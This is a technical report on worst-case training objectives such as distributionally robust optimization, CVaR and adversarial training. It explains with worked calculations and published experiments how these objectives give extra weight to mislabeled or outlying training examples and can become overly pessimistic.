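# Over-pessimism and outlier sensitivity of worst-case training objectives

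## What is a worst-case training objective, and what counts as an outlier?

A machine-learning model has adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over the training examples. A worst-case training objective replaces that average with the largest loss that an imagined adversary could cause within stated limits. Engineers use such objectives when a good average hides a bad failure, for instance when a medical model works for most patients but fails one group of them. However, training data also contain mistakes, which tend to have high losses, so an adversary searching for high losses will find them.

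### From the average to the worst case

Let z = (x, y) stand for an example with input x and label y, θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss. With n training examples, empirical risk minimization (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, solves

min over θ of (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)].

Every example has the same weight, 1/n. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that equal weighting assumes the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, which is not true when the sample is biased or the environment changes.

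Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) drops it. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training example. DRO solves

min over θ of max over Q in B_ρ(P̂) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where E_Q is the expected loss when examples come from Q. The set B_ρ(P̂) is the ambiguity set: all the distributions within a distance ρ of P̂. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given model, the adversary picks the distribution Q in the set with the highest expected loss, and training then changes the model to bring that loss down. At ρ = 0 the set contains only P̂, and DRO is ERM again.

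*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. According to *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), a good ambiguity set is large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision too cautious. The radius ρ sets the size of the set. The choice of distance matters at least as much, because it determines what the adversary can do.

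### An adversary that reweights

Divergence-based DRO measures the distance between Q and P̂ by comparing the probabilities they assign to each example. In the versions common in machine learning, Q must be zero wherever P̂ is zero, so the adversary can only change the weights of existing examples, not move them or add new ones.

Worst-case training is meant to protect against subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups between training and use. If a model does badly on a minority group, the adversary can raise that group's weight, so training has to take its errors into account. This doesn't require records of who belongs to which group.

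The simplest case is conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α. The adversary may raise the weight of any example from 1/n to at most 1/(αn). Since the weights must still sum to one, it maximizes the loss by putting all the weight on the examples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. Suppose that, of ten examples, eight have a loss of 0.5, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The ERM objective is the average of all ten losses, which is 0.8, while CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the two highest, which is 2.

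Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) explain in *DORO* that if α is set to the population share of the smallest group of interest, the adversary can pick any one group as its Q. CVaR is then at least as large as the loss on the worst-off group, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on that group's loss. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, describe the same ambiguity set as a collection of mixture components. Q belongs to the set if the training distribution equals αQ plus (1−α) times some other distribution. This means Q can be any slice of the data of size α, including a great many that don't correspond to any recognizable group.

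### An adversary that moves points

In Wasserstein DRO, the adversary can instead move training points, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ. This limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which Kuhn and colleagues explain by picturing two distributions as two piles of sand. In its basic form, the distance is the least total work (amount of sand times distance carried) needed to reshape one pile into the other.

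The limit applies only to the average distance the points move. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.1, the adversary could move every point by 0.1, or move one point by 10 and leave the other 99 alone.

Training against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball protects against test data that fall near the training points without coinciding with them, because the sample was small or the inputs have drifted. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a mathematical reason to prefer this ball to one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample puts positive probability on the training points, but a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point. The Kullback–Leibler ball therefore can never contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, whereas a Wasserstein ball can, with a confidence that depends on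 its radius ρ.

Many formulations let the adversary change inputs but not labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this by setting the cost of changing a label to infinity.

### An adversary that alters every input

The third adversary comes from computer security. Neural networks can misclassify adversarial examples, inputs that a person can hardly tell from normal ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defense as a worst-case problem, which on a training sample reads

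min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)).

In adversarial training, an adversary adds a perturbation δᵢ of size at most r to each input and leaves the label unchanged. For images, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than r. Finding the exact worst perturbation is usually intractable, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

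Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly under attack. Against the strongest attacks tested, the 2017 networks reached more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Robust accuracy can fall on test data late in training while it keeps rising on the training data, which is called robust overfitting.

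Adversarial training closely resembles Wasserstein DRO, since both let an adversary move inputs. In adversarial training, however, the adversary can move each input by at most r, and moving one input less does not let it move another further. The objective still averages over the examples, so each keeps its weight of 1/n. An example with a wrong label can still harm the model, because the objective now penalizes the model for giving the right answer anywhere within r of that input.

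### Corruption before training, shift after it

The three adversaries represent a new mix of people, drifting inputs and an attacker, all of which appear after training, whereas outliers are already in the training data. Blanchet and colleagues base their comparison of DRO and robust statistics on this difference in timing. If the data are clean but the world may change later, the modeler has reason to be pessimistic and minimizes the maximum loss over plausible distributions. If the data are already corrupted, the modeler can try to undo the corruption by searching for a plausible clean distribution that fits well. This second problem is optimistic because it minimizes the loss over both the model and the distribution.

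Peter Huber proposed the standard model of corruption in 1964. In the notation used here,

P_train = (1−ε)P + εP̃.

P is the distribution we want to learn, P̃ is an arbitrary distribution of contaminating data, and ε is the contamination level. Each training example comes from P̃ with probability ε and from P otherwise. An outlier is any example from P̃, regardless of how it looks, so outliers may have a low loss and examples from P may look strange.

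Huber's adversary can only add bad data, but a stronger adversary can also remove good data. In the adaptive model, as Blanchet and colleagues describe it, the adversary inspects n clean examples, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. It could, for example, delete every member of a small group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) includes a similar experiment, in which the adversary replaces 20% of the training pairs with high-leverage outliers, which are points placed to have a large influence on the fitted model.

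ERM is also sensitive to outliers. Under squared loss, it gives the sample mean, which a single bad point can move arbitrarily far. The question is how much more sensitive worst-case objectives are.

### Four kinds of awkward example

"Outlier" often serves as a loose word for any example that a model gets badly wrong. At least four different things hide under it.

A **mislabeled example** has a valid input but the wrong label. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) formally describes mislabeling as a change in the distribution of labels given the input, while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Some errors can be more likely than others, as when a careless annotator is more likely to label a car as a truck than as a dog. In a data set of film-review sentences, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found "Lacks depth" labeled as positive, as reported in *Characterizing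 Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. Mislabeled examples count as outliers in this report because they do not come from P.

A **measurement error** affects the recorded value, as when a sensor is noisy or a photograph is blurred. It may change every example slightly instead of ruining a few. Huber's mixture with a small ε describes such errors poorly, and a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the clean and recorded data fits better. Sometimes the modeler also knows how the noise arises. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) uses that knowledge to build the ambiguity set from distributions that would resemble the observations after being corrupted by the noise. This can be less conservative than the direct approach. A gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, is better treated as an outlier.

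A **correctly labeled hard example** comes from P and has a high loss under the current model. The "complex" examples of Maini and colleagues belong here: they need a richer model or more data than the rest, like photographs in a data set that otherwise consists of handwritten digits. Hardness is relative to a model and a moment in training, and further training may remove it. (The term "hard example" on its own covers anything with a high loss, wrong labels included.)

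A **member of a rare group** also comes from P, but from a part that the sample barely covers, and it need not be hard. Seedat and colleagues distinguish these atypical examples from foreign ones, which the true distribution could not have produced. In a dataset of digit images, for example, a digit seen from an odd camera angle is atypical, while a picture of a dog is foreign. Foreign examples are candidates for removal, but the right response to an atypical one may be to collect more like it.

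These categories overlap, since a member of a rare group can also have a wrong label, and the loss separates them poorly. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that more label noise raised the loss and lowered the model's confidence, just as greater hardness did, so a filter based on either can discard valuable hard examples along with mislabeled ones. Looking at the data directly does not always help. According to *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a detector is likely to fail where examples are sparse and their labels disagree, unless it has further assumptions.

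### Notation and the two complaints

Papers use the same letters for different things. Mądry and colleagues write ε for the perturbation budget, and Kuhn and colleagues write r for the radius of the ambiguity set. Each symbol below has only one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The fraction of highest-loss examples that CVaR averages over |
| ε | The contamination level: the fraction of the training data that consists of outliers |
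| ρ | The radius of the ambiguity set in DRO |
| r | The largest change allowed to each input in adversarial training |

One of critics' two complaints about worst-case objectives is that they give bad data points too much influence. Zhai and colleagues argue that outliers tend to have higher losses than clean examples, so DRO tends to give them large weights. In the ten-example case above, suppose the example with a loss of 3 has a wrong label. Its weight rises from one tenth under ERM to one half under CVaR, while eight other examples get no weight. Kim and colleagues show the conflict between ignoring outliers and protecting neglected groups by using one family of mixture components for both purposes. Minimizing the loss over components of size 1−ε defends against outliers by taking weight off high-loss examples, while maximizing it over components of size α defends neglected groups by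 adding weight to high-loss examples.

The other complaint, which would apply even if every label were correct, is that the adversary has too much freedom. Hu and colleagues proved that divergence-based DRO for classification tends to produce a classifier suited to the original training distribution, which defeats the purpose. They attribute this partly to the losses used in classification and partly to an ambiguity set that is "too wide".

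Outliers can make the second problem worse. If some training points lie far from all normal data, the Wasserstein distance between the observed and the true distribution grows. As *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) notes, the modeler must then choose a large ρ to keep the true distribution inside the ambiguity set, and a larger set includes more distributions that will never occur.

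## How much weight does an outlier get, and what does that do to training?

The weight a reweighting adversary gives to an outlier depends on the shape and radius of the ambiguity set. For the usual sets, a short calculation gives this weight.

The weights matter because they act directly on training, which moves the parameters against the gradient of the objective (the direction in which the objective rises fastest). Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the gradient of the DRO objective as

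q₁∇ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + qₙ∇ℓ(θ, zₙ),

where q₁, …, qₙ are the probabilities that the adversary assigns to the training points. ERM has the same formula with every q equal to 1/n. If a mislabeled point's weight rises twentyfold, it pulls on the parameters twenty times as hard.

### How each adversary sets its weights

Let wᵢ be a point's weight relative to ERM, so that wᵢ = 1 means the usual 1/n. The adversary maximizes the average of wᵢℓᵢ. The weights must average 1, and the average of f(wᵢ) must not exceed ρ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 that defines the divergence. With a multiplier η for the average and a multiplier λ for the divergence limit, the adversary can treat the points one at a time. For each point it picks the w that maximizes

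w(ℓᵢ − η) − λf(w).

Where f is smooth, a positive weight w must satisfy f′(w) = (ℓᵢ − η)/λ, so the slope of f determines how quickly the weight grows with the loss.

For CVaR, f is zero up to the cap of w = 1/α and infinite beyond it, so points with a loss above the threshold η get a weight of 1/α and points below it get zero. The threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α of points.

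The χ² divergence uses f(w) = ½(w − 1)², whose slope is w − 1. With a constant absorbed into η, the weight on point i is (ℓᵢ − η)/λ when its loss ℓᵢ exceeds η, and zero otherwise. Above that threshold, weight grows linearly with loss, with no cap on individual points.

For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f(w) = w log w − w + 1 has slope log w, so the weight is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), with τ = λ. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. Each time the loss rises by τ, the weight is multiplied by about 2.7. A larger radius means a smaller τ, so the weight rises more steeply with the loss.

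All three belong to, or are limits of, the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which has one parameter k > 1:

f_k(w) = (w^k − kw + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Above the threshold, weight grows as (ℓ − η) to the power 1/(k − 1). That power is 1 at k = 2, the χ² case. It shrinks to zero as k grows, which gives the flat weights of CVaR, and it increases without limit as k approaches 1, the KL case. Duchi and Namkoong also give the worst-case loss in a dual form, which replaces the search over n weights with a search over one number:

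max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over η of { c · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k\*])^(1/k\*) + η },

with k\* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). The expectation on the right is over the training distribution, and (ℓ − η)₊ means ℓ − η if that is positive and zero otherwise. Losses below η drop out altogether. CVaR is the case k\* = 1 and c = 1/α.

### A thousand training points

Suppose a half-trained model has 1,000 training points. Twenty have wrong labels and a loss of 4. Fifty belong to a rare group and have a loss of 1.5, and the other 930 are ordinary points with a loss of 0.2. The rare group makes up 5% of the data, so the modeler sets α = 0.05.

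Under ERM the mislabeled points have 2% of the weight. CVaR averages over the worst 50 points, which are the 20 mislabeled ones and 30 from the rare group, so the mislabeled share is 20/50, or 40%. In general, if the outliers have the highest losses, CVaR gives them a share of ε/α, or all of the weight once ε reaches α.

The χ² case needs a radius. The smallest χ² ball that contains every subgroup with a share of at least α has ρ = ½(1/α − 1), which is 9.5 here. Let s be the share of weight on the mislabeled points. Each of them then has w = 50s, and each rare point has w = 20(1 − s). The radius requires the average of w² to be at most 1 + 2ρ = 20, so

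50s² + 20(1 − s)² = 20,

which gives s = 4/7, or 57%. The matching threshold is η = 3/7, about 0.43. Ordinary points lie below it and get nothing, as the calculation assumed.

| Adversary | 20 mislabeled | 50 rare | 930 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| χ², ρ = 9.5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| KL, τ = 1 | 44.5% | 9% | 46% |
| KL, ρ = 3.0 (τ ≈ 0.63) | 86% | 4% | 10% |
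| KL, τ = 0.5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| χ², ρ = 180.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The KL ball with ρ = log 20 ≈ 3.0 is the fair comparison with CVaR at α = 0.05 and χ² at ρ = 9.5, since it is also the smallest of its kind that contains every subgroup of at least 5%. Although this objective is meant to protect the rare group, it gives that group 4% of the weight, which is less than ERM does. The weights grow exponentially with the loss, so nearly all the weight goes to the points with a loss of 4.

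The adversaries also respond differently when the loss on mislabeled points grows. Suppose the model becomes more confident about the true labels, so that this loss doubles to 8. The mislabeled points' share of the weight stays at 40% under CVaR. Under χ² it rises only to 61%, but the rare group's share falls from 43% to 26%. Under KL with τ held at 1, the mislabeled share jumps from 44.5% to 98%, so a KL adversary concentrates more on wrong labels as the model gets better at recognizing the true ones.

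Comparing weights somewhat overstates the difference from ERM, because ERM already responds more to high-loss points. With the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes, a point's pull on the model's output is one minus the probability the model gives to its label. That is 0.98 for a loss of 4 and 0.18 for a loss of 0.2. The mislabeled points are only 2% of the data, but by this measure they account for about 9% of the total pull under ERM and 46% under CVaR. Their share grows fivefold, while the weights alone suggest a twentyfold increase.

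### A radius that is larger than it needs to be

The last row of the table uses the radius that Zhai and colleagues set for χ²-DRO, ρ = ½(1/α − 1)², which is 180.5 at α = 0.05. They argue that a subgroup with share α never has a relative weight above 1/α, so the average of f(w) can't exceed f(1/α). This bound is correct but loose, because only a fraction α of the points have that weight, and the others have w = 0, where f is ½. Averaging over all the points gives the smaller radius ½(1/α − 1).

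Putting all the weight on the 20 mislabeled points gives a divergence of ½(50 − 1) = 24.5, which exceeds the radius of 9.5 but is well within 180.5. With the larger radius, the adversary therefore puts all the weight on those points, the objective equals 4, and the rare group has no effect on the gradient. The larger ball also contains a distribution concentrated on only three of the thousand points. For small α, the looser formula protects subgroups with a share of about α², not α.

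Both radii make the DRO loss an upper bound on the loss of the worst-off group, and the larger one only makes the bound looser. The larger radius may also partly explain why, in the same work, χ²-DRO did best with a larger α than CVaR on photographs of faces (0.3 compared with 0.1). Zhai and colleagues attribute this to χ²-DRO being less stable. But at α = 0.3 the larger radius already covers subgroups as small as about 16% of the data, so the two adversaries were closer in strength than their settings suggest.

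### The COMPAS experiments

To test whether such weights cause harm in practice, Zhai and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. The data set had 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups: white, non-white, male and female. They compared ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, none of which used the group labels in training.

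On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average accuracy than ERM and lower worst-group accuracy, which they are meant to improve. Their test accuracy jumped up and down from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next, while ERM's stayed steady. The DRO losses still fell smoothly on both training and test data, so the optimizer was working properly.

The loss can stay smooth while accuracy jumps because most of the data does not affect the objective. In the 1,000-point example, CVaR's threshold is η = 1.5, but a two-class model gets a point wrong once that point's loss passes about 0.69. An ordinary point could therefore go from right to wrong and back without changing the CVaR objective. This mechanism is an inference from the formulas, and the experiment did not test it directly.

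Zhai and colleagues then removed likely outliers by training a model with ERM, deleting the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and starting again with a fresh model. After five rounds they had deleted 1,000 examples. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM performed slightly worse, while the DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

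### Were the deleted examples really outliers?

The procedure deleted a fifth of the training examples only because their losses were high. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove good examples and leave bad ones in. This is a serious worry on COMPAS, where ERM reaches an accuracy of only about 69%, so the model is wrong about nearly a third of the people in the test data. Many of the 1,000 deleted examples were probably correct records of people whose behavior the available features can't predict. Deleting them would help DRO even if every label were right, because it removes the tail of high losses that DRO gives extra weight.

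Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, answers the objection that the deleted points "are not necessarily outliers" with the label-flipping test. The flipped labels were certainly wrong, they were the only change, and DRO deteriorated much more than ERM. Wrong labels are therefore enough to produce the failure, but they may not have caused it on the original data, where hard but valid examples could have had the same effect. The test also flipped a large share of the labels, 20%, so CVaR at any α up to 0.2 could put its entire weight on flipped labels.

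Discarding high-loss points does no harm if they are wrong, but if they are valid, it gives up some of the protection that DRO was supposed to provide. The method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) discounts high-loss examples by minimizing over the divergence ball instead of maximizing. In the 1,000-point example, KL weights with the sign reversed and τ = 1 would cut the mislabeled share from 2% to 0.05% and the rare group's share from 5% to 1.4%.

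### Larger data sets give a less one-sided picture

Zhai and colleagues also trained image models to recognize blond hair in CelebA (162,770 training photographs of faces) and text models to detect toxic comments in CivilComments-Wilds (269,038 training comments). The results below are test accuracies in percent, with the average before the slash and the worst group after it.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | χ²-DRO |
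|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 67.9 / 67.3 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 67.8 |
| CivilComments-Wilds | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.1 / 65.6 |

On CelebA, DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 14 points despite any outliers in the photographs, but it lowered average accuracy by about as much. On the comments, it made little difference to worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by two or three points.

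These figures make DRO look better than it would in practice, though. For each method, Zhai and colleagues chose the best α and then the best epoch, using a validation set with group labels, which a real user might not have. This selection hides how much accuracy varies during training. They measured that variation separately on CelebA, as the standard deviation of test accuracy across epochs. For average accuracy it was 0.7 points under ERM, 11.5 under CVaR and 8.9 under χ²-DRO. For worst-group accuracy it was 8.6, 21.5 and 19.1, respectively. A user who stopped at an arbitrary epoch could end up with a much worse model than those in the table.

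The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but every method did best with an α many times larger. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data are noise. If so, the formula ε/α may explain this. At α = 0.8%, the noisy examples could receive more than 60% of CVaR's weight, while at α = 10% they could receive at most 5%. Setting α to the size of the smallest group, as the theory recommends, may therefore produce a worse model than setting it higher. However, CelebA had no cleaning experiment like the one on COMPAS, so nobody has shown how much of its instability comes from bad labels.

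### Survival models with a known dose of outliers

In a simulation, the experimenter adds the outliers, so there is no dispute over which examples count as outliers. Kim and colleagues ran one for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. Of the 3,000 training examples, 90% were from a majority group, 8% were from a minority group and 2% were outliers. In the majority group, higher values of both input variables meant higher risk. Among the outliers, higher values meant lower risk, and the effect was twice as strong. The test data contained no outliers, and the minority group's share rose to 20%.

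Kim and colleagues measured performance with the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of people that the model puts in the right order of risk. Guessing scores 0.5. The C-index of χ²-DRO fluctuated widely during training. The standard Cox model, which is the ERM baseline here, stayed fairly stable but scored only about 0.55 on the worse-off group, little better than guessing. Their method, which combines DRO with discounting of suspected outliers, fluctuated just as DRO did with the discounting off and settled down with it on. Nothing else changed between those runs, so they are cleaner evidence that outliers drive the instability than the COMPAS deletions are.

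Results on real patient data were mixed. Kim and colleagues used METABRIC, a breast cancer data set, and corrupted the survival times of the 2% of training patients at highest predicted risk (5% for neural networks). They tested a version of χ²-DRO that splits the sample to simplify the calculation and another that uses the full Cox loss. With linear models, and settings tuned on the worst 10% of validation losses, the worst-group C-index was 0.50 for the standard Cox model, 0.57 for the split version and 0.46 for the full version. With neural networks the figures were 0.51, 0.53 and 0.40. The split version beat ordinary training despite the outliers while the full version did worse than guessing, so the implementation seems to matter as much here as the objective.

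### Mild settings can tolerate wrong labels

The strongest counterexample comes from image classification. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) trained sets of five networks on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 10% or 20% of the training labels. They trained each network using CVaR with a different α, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, where α = 1 is ordinary training.

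The networks at the two ends of that range are the most useful to compare because they differ only in α. With 10% of the labels wrong, test accuracy was 90.4% at α = 0.5 and 90.2% at α = 1. With 20% wrong, it was 85.4% and 83.8%. Concentrating on the highest losses did not lower test accuracy, and it seems to have helped a little at the higher noise level.

Wang and colleagues suggest that mislabeled examples have erratic losses and so don't stay selected for long, whereas a neglected group has consistently high losses. They did not track which examples CVaR selected, so this remains a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, the cap on the weights limits the influence of mislabeled examples. At α = 0.5 no example can have more than twice its normal weight, so in the 1,000-point example the mislabeled points' share of the weight would rise only from 2% to 4%. The χ² adversary has no such cap, and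 even at the equally mild radius of ρ = 0.5 it would give those points 14%.

Duchi and Namkoong used that same radius in a simulation with only 100 training points and 10% of the labels flipped. DRO had a higher average loss than ERM when the test data matched the training data, and a lower one when the true boundary between the classes had rotated far enough. They also flipped 10% of the test labels, which made the noise part of the distribution they wanted to learn, so the experiment gives little evidence about outliers that appear only in training.

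Wang and colleagues did not go below α = 0.5 because they expected small values to cause large, unstable updates, especially early in training. At α = 0.3, the model would learn from only 38 examples in a batch of 128. This problem exists even when every label is correct, but outliers make it worse. At α = 0.05, CVaR would keep six examples from each batch of 128. If 2% of the data are mislabeled and have the highest losses, about one batch in 13 would contain no mislabeled examples, while in about one batch in 23 all six selected examples would be mislabeled. The updates would differ sharply from one step to the next.

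Weights can also collapse onto valid data, so instability alone is weak evidence of bad labels. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes this for group DRO, a variant that uses known groups and raises the weight of whichever has the highest loss. On small data sets, weights that change too quickly can concentrate on a single hard group. In the paper's lung-scan data, one combination of sex and diagnosis had five training examples. Its remedy was a penalty that pulls the group weights back toward equality.

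### When the weights stop mattering

There is also a limit to how much any reweighting can help or hurt. Zhai's thesis considers models with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent until the training loss reaches zero. For a linear model with squared loss, each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example exactly. Reweighting changes the path training takes to those parameters, but it produces the same model as ERM. Zhai proves a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with squared loss.

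In one demonstration, Zhai trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The results differed only when Zhai added a penalty on the parameters large enough to keep the training loss above zero.

In a model like this, DRO's extra weight on a wrong label does no more lasting harm than ERM does, because ERM fits the wrong label too. The extra harm arises when training stops early, a penalty prevents a perfect fit, or the model is too small to fit everything. Those are also the conditions under which DRO can help a neglected group. But the theorem requires every example's weight to settle at a positive value, and CVaR doesn't meet this requirement because it gives most examples zero weight.

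## When is the worst case too pessimistic to be useful?

Hu and colleagues use three theorems about classification to argue that the DRO adversary has too much freedom. The theorems rest on different assumptions, and some pose a more serious problem for DRO in practice than others.

### Worst-case error ranks classifiers as ordinary error does

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one to another. It shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the result depends only on how many wrong answers there are. Under CVaR each error can have at most 1/α times its normal weight, so

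worst-case error = min(1, error/α).

At α = 0.05, error rates of 3% and 4% become worst-case values of 0.6 and 0.8, and all error rates of 5% or more become 1. The χ² adversary with ρ = 9.5 from the previous section gives 0.77 and 0.89 for the same two rates, and it also gives 1 for all rates of 5% or more.

The first theorem extends this to divergence-based DRO in general. Whatever the model, worst-case error rises with ordinary error until worst-case error reaches 1, both on a finite sample and on the full distribution. Choosing the regularization strength with the lowest worst-case error therefore also gives the lowest ordinary error, unless there are ties at 1.

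CVaR can favor a classifier that fails the minority group it is meant to protect. Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the data. Classifier A has an overall error rate of 3%, with all its errors in the minority group, so it is wrong on 60% of that group. Classifier B is wrong on 4% of every group. CVaR at α = 0.05, the setting meant to protect the minority, gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.8, so it prefers A. B's score is its error rate on an imaginary population that concentrates its errors from all groups. No realistic change in the mix of groups would produce that population.

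### Training with a steeper loss

Training needs a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss. The second theorem covers a family of such losses that includes the logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses. It requires a differentiable f, which excludes CVaR, and assumes an ideal case where the modeler knows the true training distribution and can choose any function as the classifier. Ordinary training then gives the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. DRO gives the same predictions wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight.

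The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the DRO classifier predicted the less likely label at some input. Examples there with the more likely label would have the higher loss, so the adversary could increase the total loss by giving them more weight. This contradicts the assumption that the adversary's weights were already the worst case.

This result counts against DRO only if the right label for an input depends on the group. If groups differ only in how common each input is, so that a given input has the same label probabilities in every group, the Bayes optimal classifier is already the best one for every group.

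The third theorem is closer to practice, since it allows finite data and any model with a single numerical output that gradient methods can train, including deep networks. It states that a stationary point of DRO (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss. If ŷ is the model's output, a steeper loss satisfies

∂ℓ_steep/∂ŷ = h(ℓ) · ∂ℓ/∂ŷ,

where h is never negative and never decreases as ℓ grows. The argument is short. At the stationary point, the adversary's weights can depend on the losses alone, with higher losses getting at least as much weight as lower ones. That relationship is h. Multiplying the slope of the original loss by h gives a new loss, and its plain average has the same zero gradient.

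For the KL adversary, h(ℓ) is proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). At τ = 1 this turns the logistic loss into the exponential loss, which Hu and colleagues give as an example of a steeper loss. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the model's output has a magnitude of 0.5 at an undecided point (an output of 0) and never exceeds 1. The gradient of the exponential loss has a magnitude of 1 at the undecided point, but about 55 at a confidently misclassified point with an output of 4 in the wrong direction. If that point has a wrong label, training now puts much more weight on fitting it.

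The added sensitivity may not improve robustness as measured by error rate. The steeper loss normally belongs to the same family as the original, so minimizing it still targets the lowest error rate on the training distribution. This requires h to be positive at the loss of an undecided point, which is always true for KL. Hu and colleagues call the condition mild, but it looks less mild for CVaR with a small α. In the 1,000-point example, the CVaR threshold was 1.5, so an undecided point, with a logistic loss of 0.69, would get no weight. That model was only half trained, so the example illustrates the problem but is not a case of the theorem. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, a steeper loss can improve robustness, although Hu and colleagues warn users to make sure the data contain no outliers.

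DRO may still help a classifier. Training a limited model with two different losses can produce classifiers with different errors in each group, even if both losses are designed to reduce ordinary error. The theorem is therefore compatible with DRO's gains in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it means that such gains are not guaranteed.

### Letting only the group shares change

Hu and colleagues have the user sort the training data into groups, such as classes, subclasses, or times and places of collection, so that the adversary can no longer weight every example separately. It can change each group's share of the data but not the mix of examples within a group. In the example above, classifier A then has a worst-case error of 60%, reached when the minority makes up all the data, and B still has 4%, so B sensibly ranks above A.

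For the χ² divergence and a moderate radius, the new objective has a simple form:

average loss + √(2ρ) · (standard deviation of the group losses).

This standard deviation weights each group in proportion to its size. The penalty applies only to differences between groups, whereas ungrouped DRO also penalizes differences between individual examples.

They compared ERM, ungrouped DRO and grouped DRO on eight data sets, using linear models, the KL divergence and ρ = 0.5. The shares of the classes could change in eight comparisons, and the shares of subclasses could change in four. The table shows some of the error rates, in percent, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Each cell lists ERM / ungrouped DRO / grouped DRO.

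| Data set and groups | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1 / 6.4 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 8.2 / 6.5 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| Letter, subclasses | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2 | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0 |

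Ungrouped DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and in nine of them it also had a higher worst-case error over group shares. It achieved the lowest worst-case value of the training loss, so the optimizer did not cause the higher errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that outliers did, but they did not test this by removing or adding any.

Grouped DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons and practically tied in the other. But on Letter with subclasses, ordinary error almost doubled while worst-case error fell by nine points. The test also used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training, so it shows how well the method handles the exact shift the user predicted. A shift that cuts across the chosen groups could give a different result.

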